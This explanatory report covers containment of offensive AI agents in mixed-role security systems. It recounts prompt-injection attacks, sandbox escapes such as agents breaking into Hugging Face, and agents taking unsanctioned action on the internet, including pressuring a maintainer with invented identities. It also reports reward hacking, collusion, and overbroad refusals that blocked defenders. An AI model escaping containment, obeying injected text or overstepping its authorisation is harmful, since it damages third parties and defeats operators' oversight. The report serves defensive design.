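# Containing offensive agents inside multi-agent AI systems that also have defensive roles

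## Systems that combine offensive and defensive agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command, then uses the result to choose the next one. Security teams have begun to run several of these agents together. Some attack the team's own software to find flaws, while others sort the findings, write repairs and release the corrected version. A multi-agent system in which some agents attack and others defend, repair or deploy is a mixed-role system. Its offensive agent has tools and permission to find and exploit software flaws in specified targets. Its restrained agents have more limited tools, more limited permissions or models with stronger safeguards. An orchestrator, which can be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns tasks and passes results between agents.

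An agent that can break into a company's test system could also break into other systems if it can reach them over the network. Operators therefore want containment, meaning limits enforced outside the model on what an agent can reach or affect. They also need the offensive agent's results to reach the other agents, and much of the difficulty comes from allowing this while keeping the offensive agent contained.

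### Why defenders attack their own software

Conventional scanners match software against lists of known flaws. A match shows that a flaw may be present, but often not whether an attacker could use it. An exploit is an input or a sequence of steps that uses a flaw to cause damage. If it works, it shows that an attacker could use the flaw in the copy of the software on which it ran. A team can then rank that flaw above those that are only suspected. Whoever writes the repair can see which part of the code the attack went through, and can run the exploit again to test the repair.

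Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, sells an offensive agent called Red Agent. Wiz (2026) describes the agent's test of a community platform that was meant to be open only to logged-in members. The agent read the code that the public login page sends to every browser, found an identifier there and tried it as a credential. The platform returned its full member list. The scan took five minutes. A conventional scanner would have had no signature to match, because the flaw was in the platform's own logic. According to Wiz's own figures, published in a later announcement, the agent found more than 10,000 confirmed critical risks during its preview period, and 70% of the organisations that switched it on learned of a serious flaw they had not known about.

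*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests repair more directly. In its experiment, a red agent and a blue agent alternated on a pharmacy management application that had ten selected flaws and ran in an isolated container. The red agent probed the application for up to 30 turns and reported the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the root cause. The blue agent read the report, changed the source code and restarted the application, with up to three retries if the repair failed. A check then showed whether the flaw was gone before the next round began. The experiment ran for at most five rounds.

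An attack can also fail because the repair broke the application, so the researchers scored each flaw on whether the attack failed and whether the service still worked.

- True defence success rate = (flaws where the attack fails and the service works) ÷ (all flaws tested)
- Service disruption rate = (flaws where the attack fails and the service is broken) ÷ (all flaws tested)

By the fifth round the true success rate had reached 90%, and the disruption rate stayed at zero throughout. In a comparison system with only defensive agents, disruption went as high as 60%. The red-blue pair also used about 18% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to precise attack reports, which meant the blue agent didn't have to search and rewrite the code broadly. However, the test covered only ten flaws in one application, so a single flaw moves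 the success rate by ten percentage points.

### Systems in use

Wiz presented three agents at Google's cloud conference in April 2026. Red attacks, Blue investigates signs of intrusion, and Green traces a flaw to its cause and works out a fix. According to ITPro's *'The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes'* (2026), Red can invoke Green after it finds a vulnerability, and Blue can try to catch Red's intrusions to test the customer's detection. All three use a shared map of the customer's cloud systems, identities and data, which Wiz calls the Security Graph.

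Customers decide how much happens without human involvement. In Wiz's example, a high-confidence verdict from Green immediately triggers a fix, such as closing public access to stored files, while a less certain verdict goes to a developer for approval. In Computer Weekly's *Wiz founder*, Wiz co-founder Yinon Costica described more extensive automation, from discovering a risk to fixing the code and redeploying it in production. Wiz's parent company, Google Cloud, sounds more cautious and has written that fully autonomous fixing, in which AI changes code and configurations by itself, is not yet ready.

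Microsoft's equivalent is Perception, which the company announced in July 2026 and moved partly out of preview in November. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) divides the work in the same way: red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect and triage threats, and green agents fix problems. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) lists four blue agents as generally available, along with a Recon Agent that finds and validates weaknesses. The agent that runs penetration tests on web applications was still in preview. A playbook, Microsoft's term for a coordinated series of steps, can take an application from that test to a proposed fix in its code repository.

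Microsoft promises on its product page that each agent will have narrow access rights, that humans will approve critical actions and that everything the agents do will be logged. It also promises automatic hand-offs, "so a finding moves straight to a fix". According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense*, every agent gets the same continuously updated picture of the organisation's assets, identities and past incidents. These descriptions of the design provide little evidence of how well the controls hold when an agent works against them.

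More detail is public about Atlantis, the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran that two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, set out how work passes from the attacking side to the repairing side:

1. Bug-finding modules search for an input that crashes the target. They combine language models with fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs.
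2. A manager program reruns the input in an environment identical to the organisers' and checks that the crash is real.
3. The manager compares the record of function calls at the crash with earlier ones and discards duplicates.
4. The patching module receives the input and writes a repair.
5. The manager tests the repair before submitting it.

The rules allowed teams to submit patches without proof of a flaw, but Kim and colleagues started from a proof because they wanted precise patches. In their incomplete logs, only 118 of 1,003 crashing inputs passed verification, which shows why the manager's checks were worth having. The patching module produced 47 patches, of which 41 passed. In the official scoring, Atlantis found 43 of 70 vulnerabilities. Its offensive side had a narrower job than Wiz's Red Agent because it only had to produce a reproducible crash, not steal data or move between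 machines. Its internet access was limited to approved language models and the resources needed to build the system. Microsoft has since chosen the same team to lead a new security research lab, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026).

### Capability and authority

Agents with names such as "red" and "green" differ in what they can do only if they differ in capability or authority. Capability is what an agent is able to do, given its model and tools. Authority is what the surrounding system lets it do, through credentials, tools and network access. For example, an agent may know how to empty a database but have no route to one, while a deployment script may hold the master password but be unable to work out how to misuse it.

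In the RvB experiment on the pharmacy application, the red and blue agents ran on the same model, Google's gemini-3.0-flash, and both could run shell commands. They differed in their instructions, their surrounding software and the material they received. Huang and colleagues chose the model for the blue agent because repair requires a strong grasp of code, which an attacker also needs. They did not test whether the blue agent would attack if asked, but an instruction to act as a repair engineer does not remove the model's knowledge of exploits. It only changes which behaviour is likely, and a different instruction can reverse that.

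Their other experiment used different models for different roles. The attacking side wrote jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse, and the defending side wrote rules to block them. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 to devise attack strategies because that role needed a capable model that seldom refuses. They chose GPT-4o-mini for the defence, citing its strong safety training. Choosing models this way can make a restrained agent less able or less willing to attack, but the researchers were aiming for good performance in each role and did not measure the difference.

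A commercial product's label does not show which model it uses. ITPro understands that Wiz uses a mix of models, depending on what the customer needs. According to HotHardware, Perception selects models for quality, reliability, speed and cost. Those criteria do not include a weaker ability to attack.

An agent can also gain authority while it works. When the Red Agent finds passwords and keys on public websites or in public code, part of its job is to connect to the services that issued them and test what they open. In one case that Wiz reports, the agent read files on a cloud server and obtained live service-account credentials that the operator had not given it. Information can also make an agent more capable. Costica argues that defenders have an advantage because the same model does much better when it knows the environment, and Computer Weekly quotes him urging them to share that context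 with it. An agent that has this context would keep the advantage if it escaped its limits.

### An example system

A company that sells booking software to hotels might run an attacker agent against a staging copy of the software, a working duplicate with invented customers. Three restrained agents would handle triage, repair and deployment. An orchestrator would start each agent in turn, and all of them would use a shared findings store, a database of every finding and its current status.

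| Part | Tools | Credentials | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker agent | Shell, web client, code for building exploits | Test accounts on the staging copy | Report, steps to reproduce the flaw, working exploit |
| Triage agent | Exploit replay on a fresh staging copy, code search | Read access to source code and the list of company systems | Confirmed or rejected finding, severity rank |
| Repair agent | Code editor, test runner | Write access to a separate branch of the code | Patch, test results |
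| Deployment agent | Build and release tools | Release key for production | New version in production, or a rollback |
| Orchestrator | Task queue, messages to all agents | Permission to start any agent and issue its credentials | Assignments, forwarded results, log |
| Findings store | None (a database) | Read and write access for every agent | Findings, notes, status of each repair |

Suppose the attacker agent finds that a guest can read other guests' invoices by changing a number in a web address. It writes a report and attaches the exploit. The triage agent replays the exploit, confirms it and rates the flaw as serious. The repair agent adds the missing permission check, and the attacker agent tries the exploit again on the patched copy. When the exploit fails and the ordinary tests pass, the deployment agent releases the new version. The company can require a person to approve the release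 first, an option that Wiz and Microsoft both offer.

The attacker agent in this company works in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts files, processes and network access. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that Google has added a similar option to its repair tool CodeMender. Wiz, by contrast, has run its Red Agent against production environments, the live systems that customers use.

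The exploits and the release key belong to separate agents, but the attacker agent's report sets off a series of steps that ends in production. An agent's effective authority includes the authority of every agent it can cause to act, so the attacker agent's may be much wider than its row in the table shows.

### Where failures come from

Harm from such a system can begin with the user, with the model or with somebody outside.

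Misuse occurs when a person with legitimate access gives the system a harmful task. For example, an employee of the booking company might enter a competitor's website as the target, and the agents could break into it while following their instructions perfectly. AI companies try to prevent misuse by choosing their customers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, because of concerns about misuse.

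An agent misbehaves when it takes a harmful action nobody asked for. If told to show how serious a flaw is, the attacker agent might find a forgotten production password in the staging copy and use it to log in to the real database. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, gives one explanation in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. She argues that training models to attain results often leads to reward hacking, where a model meets the measure of success in a way its developers did not intend. She adds that agents will collude with other agents "without needing to be compromised". Her statement is an argument for products Microsoft sells against this danger, and it includes no measurements.

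An outsider can turn the system against its owner, usually by prompt injection. This means placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The outsider could hide such text in an open-source library that the booking software uses and wait for the attacker agent to read it. Offensive agents are exposed to this because their work involves reading unfamiliar code and replies from systems they do not control.

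Which defences work depends partly on the cause. Vetting customers does not stop an instruction hidden in a library, and filtering for hidden instructions does not stop an employee who openly types a harmful request. Limiting what the agent can reach helps in all of these cases because it reduces the blast radius, which is the worst damage the agent could do with its access.

### Least privilege and confinement

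Most attempts to set such limits draw on two ideas from the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for secure systems, including least privilege. As the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* words it, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges can do little damage through an accident, an error or an attack. The rule fits the deployment agent well, because a release follows a known series of steps. It is harder to apply to the attacker agent, because nobody can list in advance which commands an undiscovered exploit will need.

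In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. His example was a customer who gives private data to a service and does not want the service to pass it on to the service's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, which the service writes and another program reads later; legitimate channels, such as the bill the service sends; and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on the machine's load. He also noted that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too.

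The booking company can cut the attacker agent's network access and erase the sandbox after every run, but the triage and repair agents still have to read the attacker agent's report. The company can limit that report to a few fixed fields, or have a separate program rerun the exploit before any other agent sees the finding, much as the manager in Atlantis does. It cannot block the reports entirely without losing the findings it runs the attacker agent to get.

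## Three views on whether the offensive agent can be contained

People disagree about whether a company can control the routes it must leave open for an offensive agent's findings. The debate intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of hacking ability had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) discusses that incident alongside similar ones at Anthropic.

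The boundary view is that containment works if the limits are explicit and something other than the model enforces them. Supporters of the intruder view would treat an agent that can find new flaws as an attacker who is already inside the system. Supporters of the restricted-access view accept containment as a way to reduce damage, but think AI companies must also limit who can use the most capable models. Most people who hold these views have written about AI companies' own tests or about coding assistants, and few have discussed mixed-role systems, in which the offensive agent's output is supposed to cause changes elsewhere.

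### The boundary view

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey research on attacks against agents. They argue that seemingly different failures, such as prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory, often have the same cause: two parts of a system that should have stayed separate did not. They identify five boundaries where this can happen, and the last column of the table applies each boundary to the hotel booking company.

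| Boundary | What should happen | A failure at the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's input remains a request or data and cannot override the system's own instructions | A tester types that the target list no longer applies, and the attacker agent drops it |
| Agent–tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | A scanner's output contains an instruction, and the attacker agent obeys it |
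| Agent–execution | The system can check, delay or block a decision before it takes effect | The attacker agent writes code that reads a stored password, and the code runs unchecked |
| Agent–agent | One agent's message is a limited contribution and does not control the others | A report tells the triage agent to skip the replay, and it does |
| System–environment | Web pages, documents and other outside content remain observations | A comment in an open-source library sends the attacker agent to another company's server |

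Information has to cross these boundaries for the system to work, so Jing and colleagues do not count every crossing as a failure. They give each interface *i* between two components a contract:

Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ)

The contract's four terms are the trust, authority, capability and state that the interface allows. A transfer violates isolation only if its effect exceeds one of these limits. For example, the contract between the attacker agent and the triage agent could let the attacker submit a report with a description and an exploit, but not use the report to mark its own finding as confirmed.

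Failures can also spread from one boundary to the next. Suppose a sentence hidden in a library leads the attacker agent to write a false report, the triage agent accepts the report, and the deployment agent releases a harmful change. Jing and colleagues would call the system–environment boundary primary, because it failed first, and would treat the later failures as propagation. The company would then know where the failure began and which later checks should have stopped it.

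On this view, ordinary software can enforce such limits even when the model is mistaken about its situation. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an attack on the data company Snowflake's AI agent. Snowflake had listed `cat`, a command that displays files, as safe to run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code repository got the agent to run a `cat` command with a second command nested inside it, which downloaded and ran malicious code. Willison does not trust such lists. He prefers to assume that an agent can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to put it in a deterministic sandbox, which applies fixed rules that no prompt can change.

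Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a product built on this idea by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The product routes an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. Before the system carries out an action, the checkpoint sends it to a policy gate, a component outside the model that refuses anything no rule permits. The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier, such as one that blocks web requests after the agent has read customer data. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, says the sandbox exists so that the policy layer is "the only way out of the box".

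Microsoft makes a similar case for its Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a choice between human review, which is safer but limits what an agent can do by itself, and standing credentials, which let it act freely but increase the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

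Finally, supporters argue that recent failures show poor construction, not that containment is impossible. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped in the same way and attacked most networks. Ptacek thinks the July incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also draws old lessons from the incident, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials. The attacker used familiar methods, although its speed and autonomy were new.

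TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* puts this most strongly. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells software for running development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scoring scheme from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score:

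- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit depends on cooperation, and the program inside can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit and nobody can reverse it while the program runs.
- 4: the protected resource is not in the sandbox at all.

The booking company's release key would score 4 if it existed only on the deployment agent's machine, since the attacker agent would have no copy to steal. In OpenAI's case, the sandbox had only one permitted exit, a proxy, which is a program that relays network traffic. The executive gives that boundary a 2 and argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox.

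His own exercise does not establish that. He tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public accounts and mostly could not, because OpenAI had not explained how it isolated the computing or which files the agents could reach. He also acknowledges that nearly all the scores in the taxonomy's dataset come from product documentation, with little hands-on testing. The scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails and does not score how quickly a warning reaches a person.

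Other supporters also admit weaknesses. Brooker says that Strands Box has to trust more code than simpler sandboxes do, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. Jing and colleagues report that research on isolating agents from one another is less systematic than research on attacks through user input. They add that a defence may fail after another component has transformed the information, and that a strong defence at one interface does not make the whole system safe. These gaps are serious for a mixed-role system because its findings must pass between agents and usually change form on the way.

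### The intruder view

The bugs that worry Brooker matter more when the program inside the sandbox is good at finding bugs, because an offensive agent can use that skill on the code that contains it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that containing an agent with a virtual machine, software that imitates a complete computer, "won't work". He links to tests by the security firm Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped. Trail of Bits attributes the escape to the attack surface, meaning all the code that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Even running the machine with a display adds to the attack surface.

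Schneier quotes Trail of Bits, but his verdict is broader than the company's. It wrote that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough and that people have to reassess the quality of their sandboxes. Someone who holds the boundary view could agree with both points and build a smaller, stronger sandbox.

Some researchers have tried to design a containment system on the assumption that the model will attack it. Schneier on Security's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) reproduces the summary of one such proposal, called Guillotine. Its designers expect that a hostile model may study both the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the hardware under it. They conclude that existing techniques are useful but that fundamentally new ones are also needed. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whose group works on making sandbox escapes harder, told Harvard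 Gazette that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed such work as preparing for science fiction.

The intruder view can apply even when the agent is not hostile. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for unsanctioned actions by an agent pursuing its task. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) writes that this kind of hacking, done by an AI system on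 its own and without malice, is potentially more destabilising than people's use of AI to hack.

An offensive agent may also interpret its authorisation differently than its operator intended. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* warns that permission to attack a company's own systems does not limit where the agent goes, and that it may attack suppliers who never agreed. If the booking company's staging copy connects to a real payment provider, the attacker agent might treat the provider as part of the target.

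The view's other main premise is that trusted software outside the sandbox can break the boundary. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by a security practitioner, draws on seven case studies of popular coding tools. In each, a restricted agent broke the intended boundary by interacting with trusted software outside its sandbox. The commentary concludes that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. At the booking company, this means the findings store, the orchestrator and all three restrained agents, so a sandbox around the attacker agent alone would leave out most of what the company needs to protect.

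Holders of this view borrow from how companies deal with human intruders and disloyal staff. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* recommends limiting an agent's access, monitoring its actions and keeping people in charge, because an agent can hold legitimate credentials and improvise when something blocks it. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* divides attacks through hijacked AI applications into stages, as security teams already do for other intrusions. One late stage is lateral movement, in which the attack spreads from its first victim to other users, devices or systems. Dividing an attack into stages lets a company try to stop it at several points, even if it misses the start.

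### Green's attempt to referee

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) gives the fullest account of why better sandboxes may not be enough. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, does not fit neatly into any camp and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He describes a disagreement between security specialists who think that AI companies simply need better infrastructure and people who work on alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match those of its developers. The alignment researchers expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to find a way around any sandbox, so they want to ensure that it does not aim to do harm.

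Green first sides with the security specialists. He argues that AI companies have not done containment properly, so nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are at fault. He blames organisation as well as technology, and judges that OpenAI had no security team with clear authority over its training and evaluation runs as of that summer.

But Green does not think that fixing the infrastructure would be enough. Agents are most useful when they can get information from the internet, a database or a tool, and each source connects them to something outside the sandbox. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls are still useful because they force all the traffic through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting that traffic.

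He considers inspection one of the hardest problems. Agents produce more data than people can read, and a person might not recognise disguised malicious data. Another model therefore has to do the inspecting, and it will probably be cheaper and less capable than the model it inspects. Anyone who does not trust models to behave now has to trust the inspecting model. Green mentions one sign of trouble but warns against making too much of it. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the July attack, it found that Sol often adopted the attacking agent's point of view uncritically.

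Green then raises a danger that he thinks neither camp has properly considered. A well-aligned, well-contained agent may still obey an instruction from someone who has no right to give it. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the July incident that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along. Green fears that such instructions could spread from agent to agent while every agent stays in its sandbox and does what it is told. He concludes that sandboxes are necessary but only a small part of the solution.

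His argument about inspection applies less strictly to the booking company than to an AI company training a general-purpose model. The attacker agent needs a lot of information but does not have to send much out. Neither fixed report fields nor an automatic replay of the exploit requires judgement from a warden model. But the repair agent may need a plain-language explanation, and his worry about obedient agents applies fully to that text.

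### The restricted-access view

AI companies that hold back their most capable models argue instead from the size of the possible damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown as models have become more capable and companies have given them more access. If the chance of a failure fell by half while the potential damage tripled, the expected harm would still rise by 50%.

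Another part of the argument is that no single defence is complete. In one prompt injection test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. Anthropic therefore puts most of its engineering effort into containment, which does not rely on the model making the right choice.

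Containment has also failed at Anthropic. Its Cowork product runs Claude's code in a virtual machine and has to let that code contact Anthropic's servers. An attacker hid instructions in a file, along with a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its approved list. Anthropic has since fixed the problem, but the case shows how an agent can cause harm through a route its operator opened on purpose.

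If a company cannot limit the damage well enough by these means, it can hold back the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because the potential damage was too great. It expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve, although some risk will remain. In November, Business Standard reported that Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos.

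OpenAI has since released a model of this kind while holding back some of its functions. The New Indian Express reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws across well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to restrict access at first, use several layers of safeguards, and monitor long sequences of actions more closely. It accepted that stronger safeguards could sometimes interfere with legitimate work.

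The release began on 3 September with selected organisations, and OpenAI promised in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) still described a separate GPT-6 Astra Cyber model as upcoming.

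Restricting access to a model is a form of containment that starts before anyone builds a mixed-role system, because it determines which companies can give their offensive agent the strongest model. Within the system, an operator can similarly give the repair agent a more heavily safeguarded model than the attacker agent, much as Huang and colleagues did in their jailbreak experiment. But the repair agent might then refuse to handle the exploit it needs. Such refusals can be broad. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 would not edit the essay because of its topic.

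That essay's main objection is that restrictions hurt defenders. Hugging Face first tried models whose makers restrict cybersecurity work, but the restrictions blocked it. It then used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some American companies have special access to the restricted functions, but the essay supposes that Hugging Face did not qualify. The consultancy Luta Security reaches the same conclusion about restrictions and advises against tighter safeguards on public models.

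If Ptacek is right that a 2025 model with good tools could have carried out the July escape, holding back the newest models leaves much of the danger in place. Limits on customers could not have prevented that escape, because it happened while OpenAI itself was testing an unreleased model. Restricted access can reduce the number of people who misuse a strong offensive agent, but everyone allowed to run one still has to contain it.

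### Where the views agree and what divides them

The three views overlap more than the argument over July suggests. Green wants sandboxes, Anthropic spends most of its effort on containment, and the SC Media commentary calls for authorisation outside the model even though it predicts that agents will test every boundary. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, takes a middle position that many people who hold these views could accept. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run.

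Under all three views, a poorly built sandbox is likely to fail, so the incident cannot show which view is right. The views differ on what happens when an operator builds the system well, which depends on four factual questions.

1. **Do permissions hold?** The booking company can issue the attacker agent nothing but test accounts, yet the agent may find other credentials or do harm with a permission it legitimately has. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The boundary view needs permissions precise enough to prevent this without stopping the agent from finding flaws.

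2. **Do sandboxes hold?** A sandbox that stops ordinary malware may not stop an agent that can discover a new flaw in the sandbox itself. If careful construction keeps such agents in, the boundary view gains a great deal. If capable agents keep getting out of well-built sandboxes, there is a stronger case for planning around an intruder and for restricting the models.

3. **Can useful communication stay clean?** The attacker agent's findings have to reach the other agents without carrying harmful instructions or false claims that those agents then act on. Anthropic notes that a subordinate agent can help by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. It can also make matters worse if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from inside the system.

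4. **Do limited agents stay limited in combination?** CoSAI recommends that authority should narrow, and never expand, each time one agent delegates to another. At the booking company authority widens instead, because the attacker agent's report can lead to a release in production. Each agent can stay within its own permissions while the chain as a whole does something that the company never meant to allow.

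## Limiting what a strong agent is permitted to do

The booking company wants a strong model for its attacker agent, so it cannot make the agent safe by making it less capable. It can still limit which tools the agent may use, on which targets, with which credentials and for how long.

Researchers have built several designs that limit what an agent is permitted to do, mostly to stop prompt injection, and they assume the model would do its job if hostile text did not mislead it. An offensive agent may also look for a way past its limits on its own, and some of the designs handle that much better than others.

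### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads emails, web pages or anything else that an outsider might have written. The quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process goes like this:

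1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it cannot make the assistant delete files, because only a model without tools reads it. Willison lets the privileged model see that model's answers only if the controller can check them against a fixed list. At the booking company, a severity rank of "low", "medium" or "high" could go straight to a privileged model, but a written description of the flaw could not.

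Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the correct steps but sends the document to the attacker.

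They designed CaMeL to close this gap. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Since the meeting notes are untrusted, the address taken from them is untrusted too. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might permit only recipients the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

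The interpreter can do this because each value carries a provenance label, which records where the value came from and how far the system trusts it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the label also records who may read the value.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but cannot add a new one. As a separate protection, CaMeL's policies limit what data can go into each step.

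That protection depends on someone writing good policies and keeping them up to date. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, notes that CaMeL also assumes the request is trustworthy, and that several permitted data flows could still combine into a harmful one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a fake cookie notice that got past extra checks on an agent operating a computer, because the checks could not reliably distinguish it from a real one.

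*MetaPermit* (2026) reports tests in which very few attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this was often because the agent had not finished the user's task. It would return a list of emails or the text of a document without answering their question.

The guarantee can also break when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent notifications and an orchestrator directed both. CaMeL protected each agent, but without data policies. They hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email to its plan.

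Protecting the agents individually still reduced the success rate of attacks in the researchers' benchmark from 12.9% to 0.2%. A revised version, which sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, reduced it to 0.0%. This version completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. The booking company would recreate the original fault if its orchestrator pasted the attacker agent's report into the repair agent's instructions.

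CaMeL suits the deployment agent's predictable releases but is a poor fit for the attacker agent, which chooses each attempt based on how the target responded to the last one. The company could let the agent write a new plan after each response, but the planner would then be reading untrusted text, which CaMeL is meant to prevent. CaMeL's restricted language is another obstacle. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's Python does not allow agents to define their own functions or use recursive ones. The attacker agent could hand ordinary exploit code to a separate tool, but the interpreter could not track what happened inside that tool.

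### Giving the reader and the actor different tools

A simpler design lets each agent plan its own work but gives it only some of the tools. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents. They took attacks from a public challenge to write hostile emails that make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Of 22,899 distinct attacks, 649 succeeded against a single agent running the model gpt-5-mini. They used those 649 to compare four arrangements.

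In the two-agent versions, a reader agent could read emails and store a summary, but had no tool for sending anything. An actor agent could send emails but saw only the summary. In the versions with structured output, the summary had to fit a form with fields for the sender, the subject, a short description and any action items.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
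| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with separate tools | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with separate tools and structured output | 0 | 0% |

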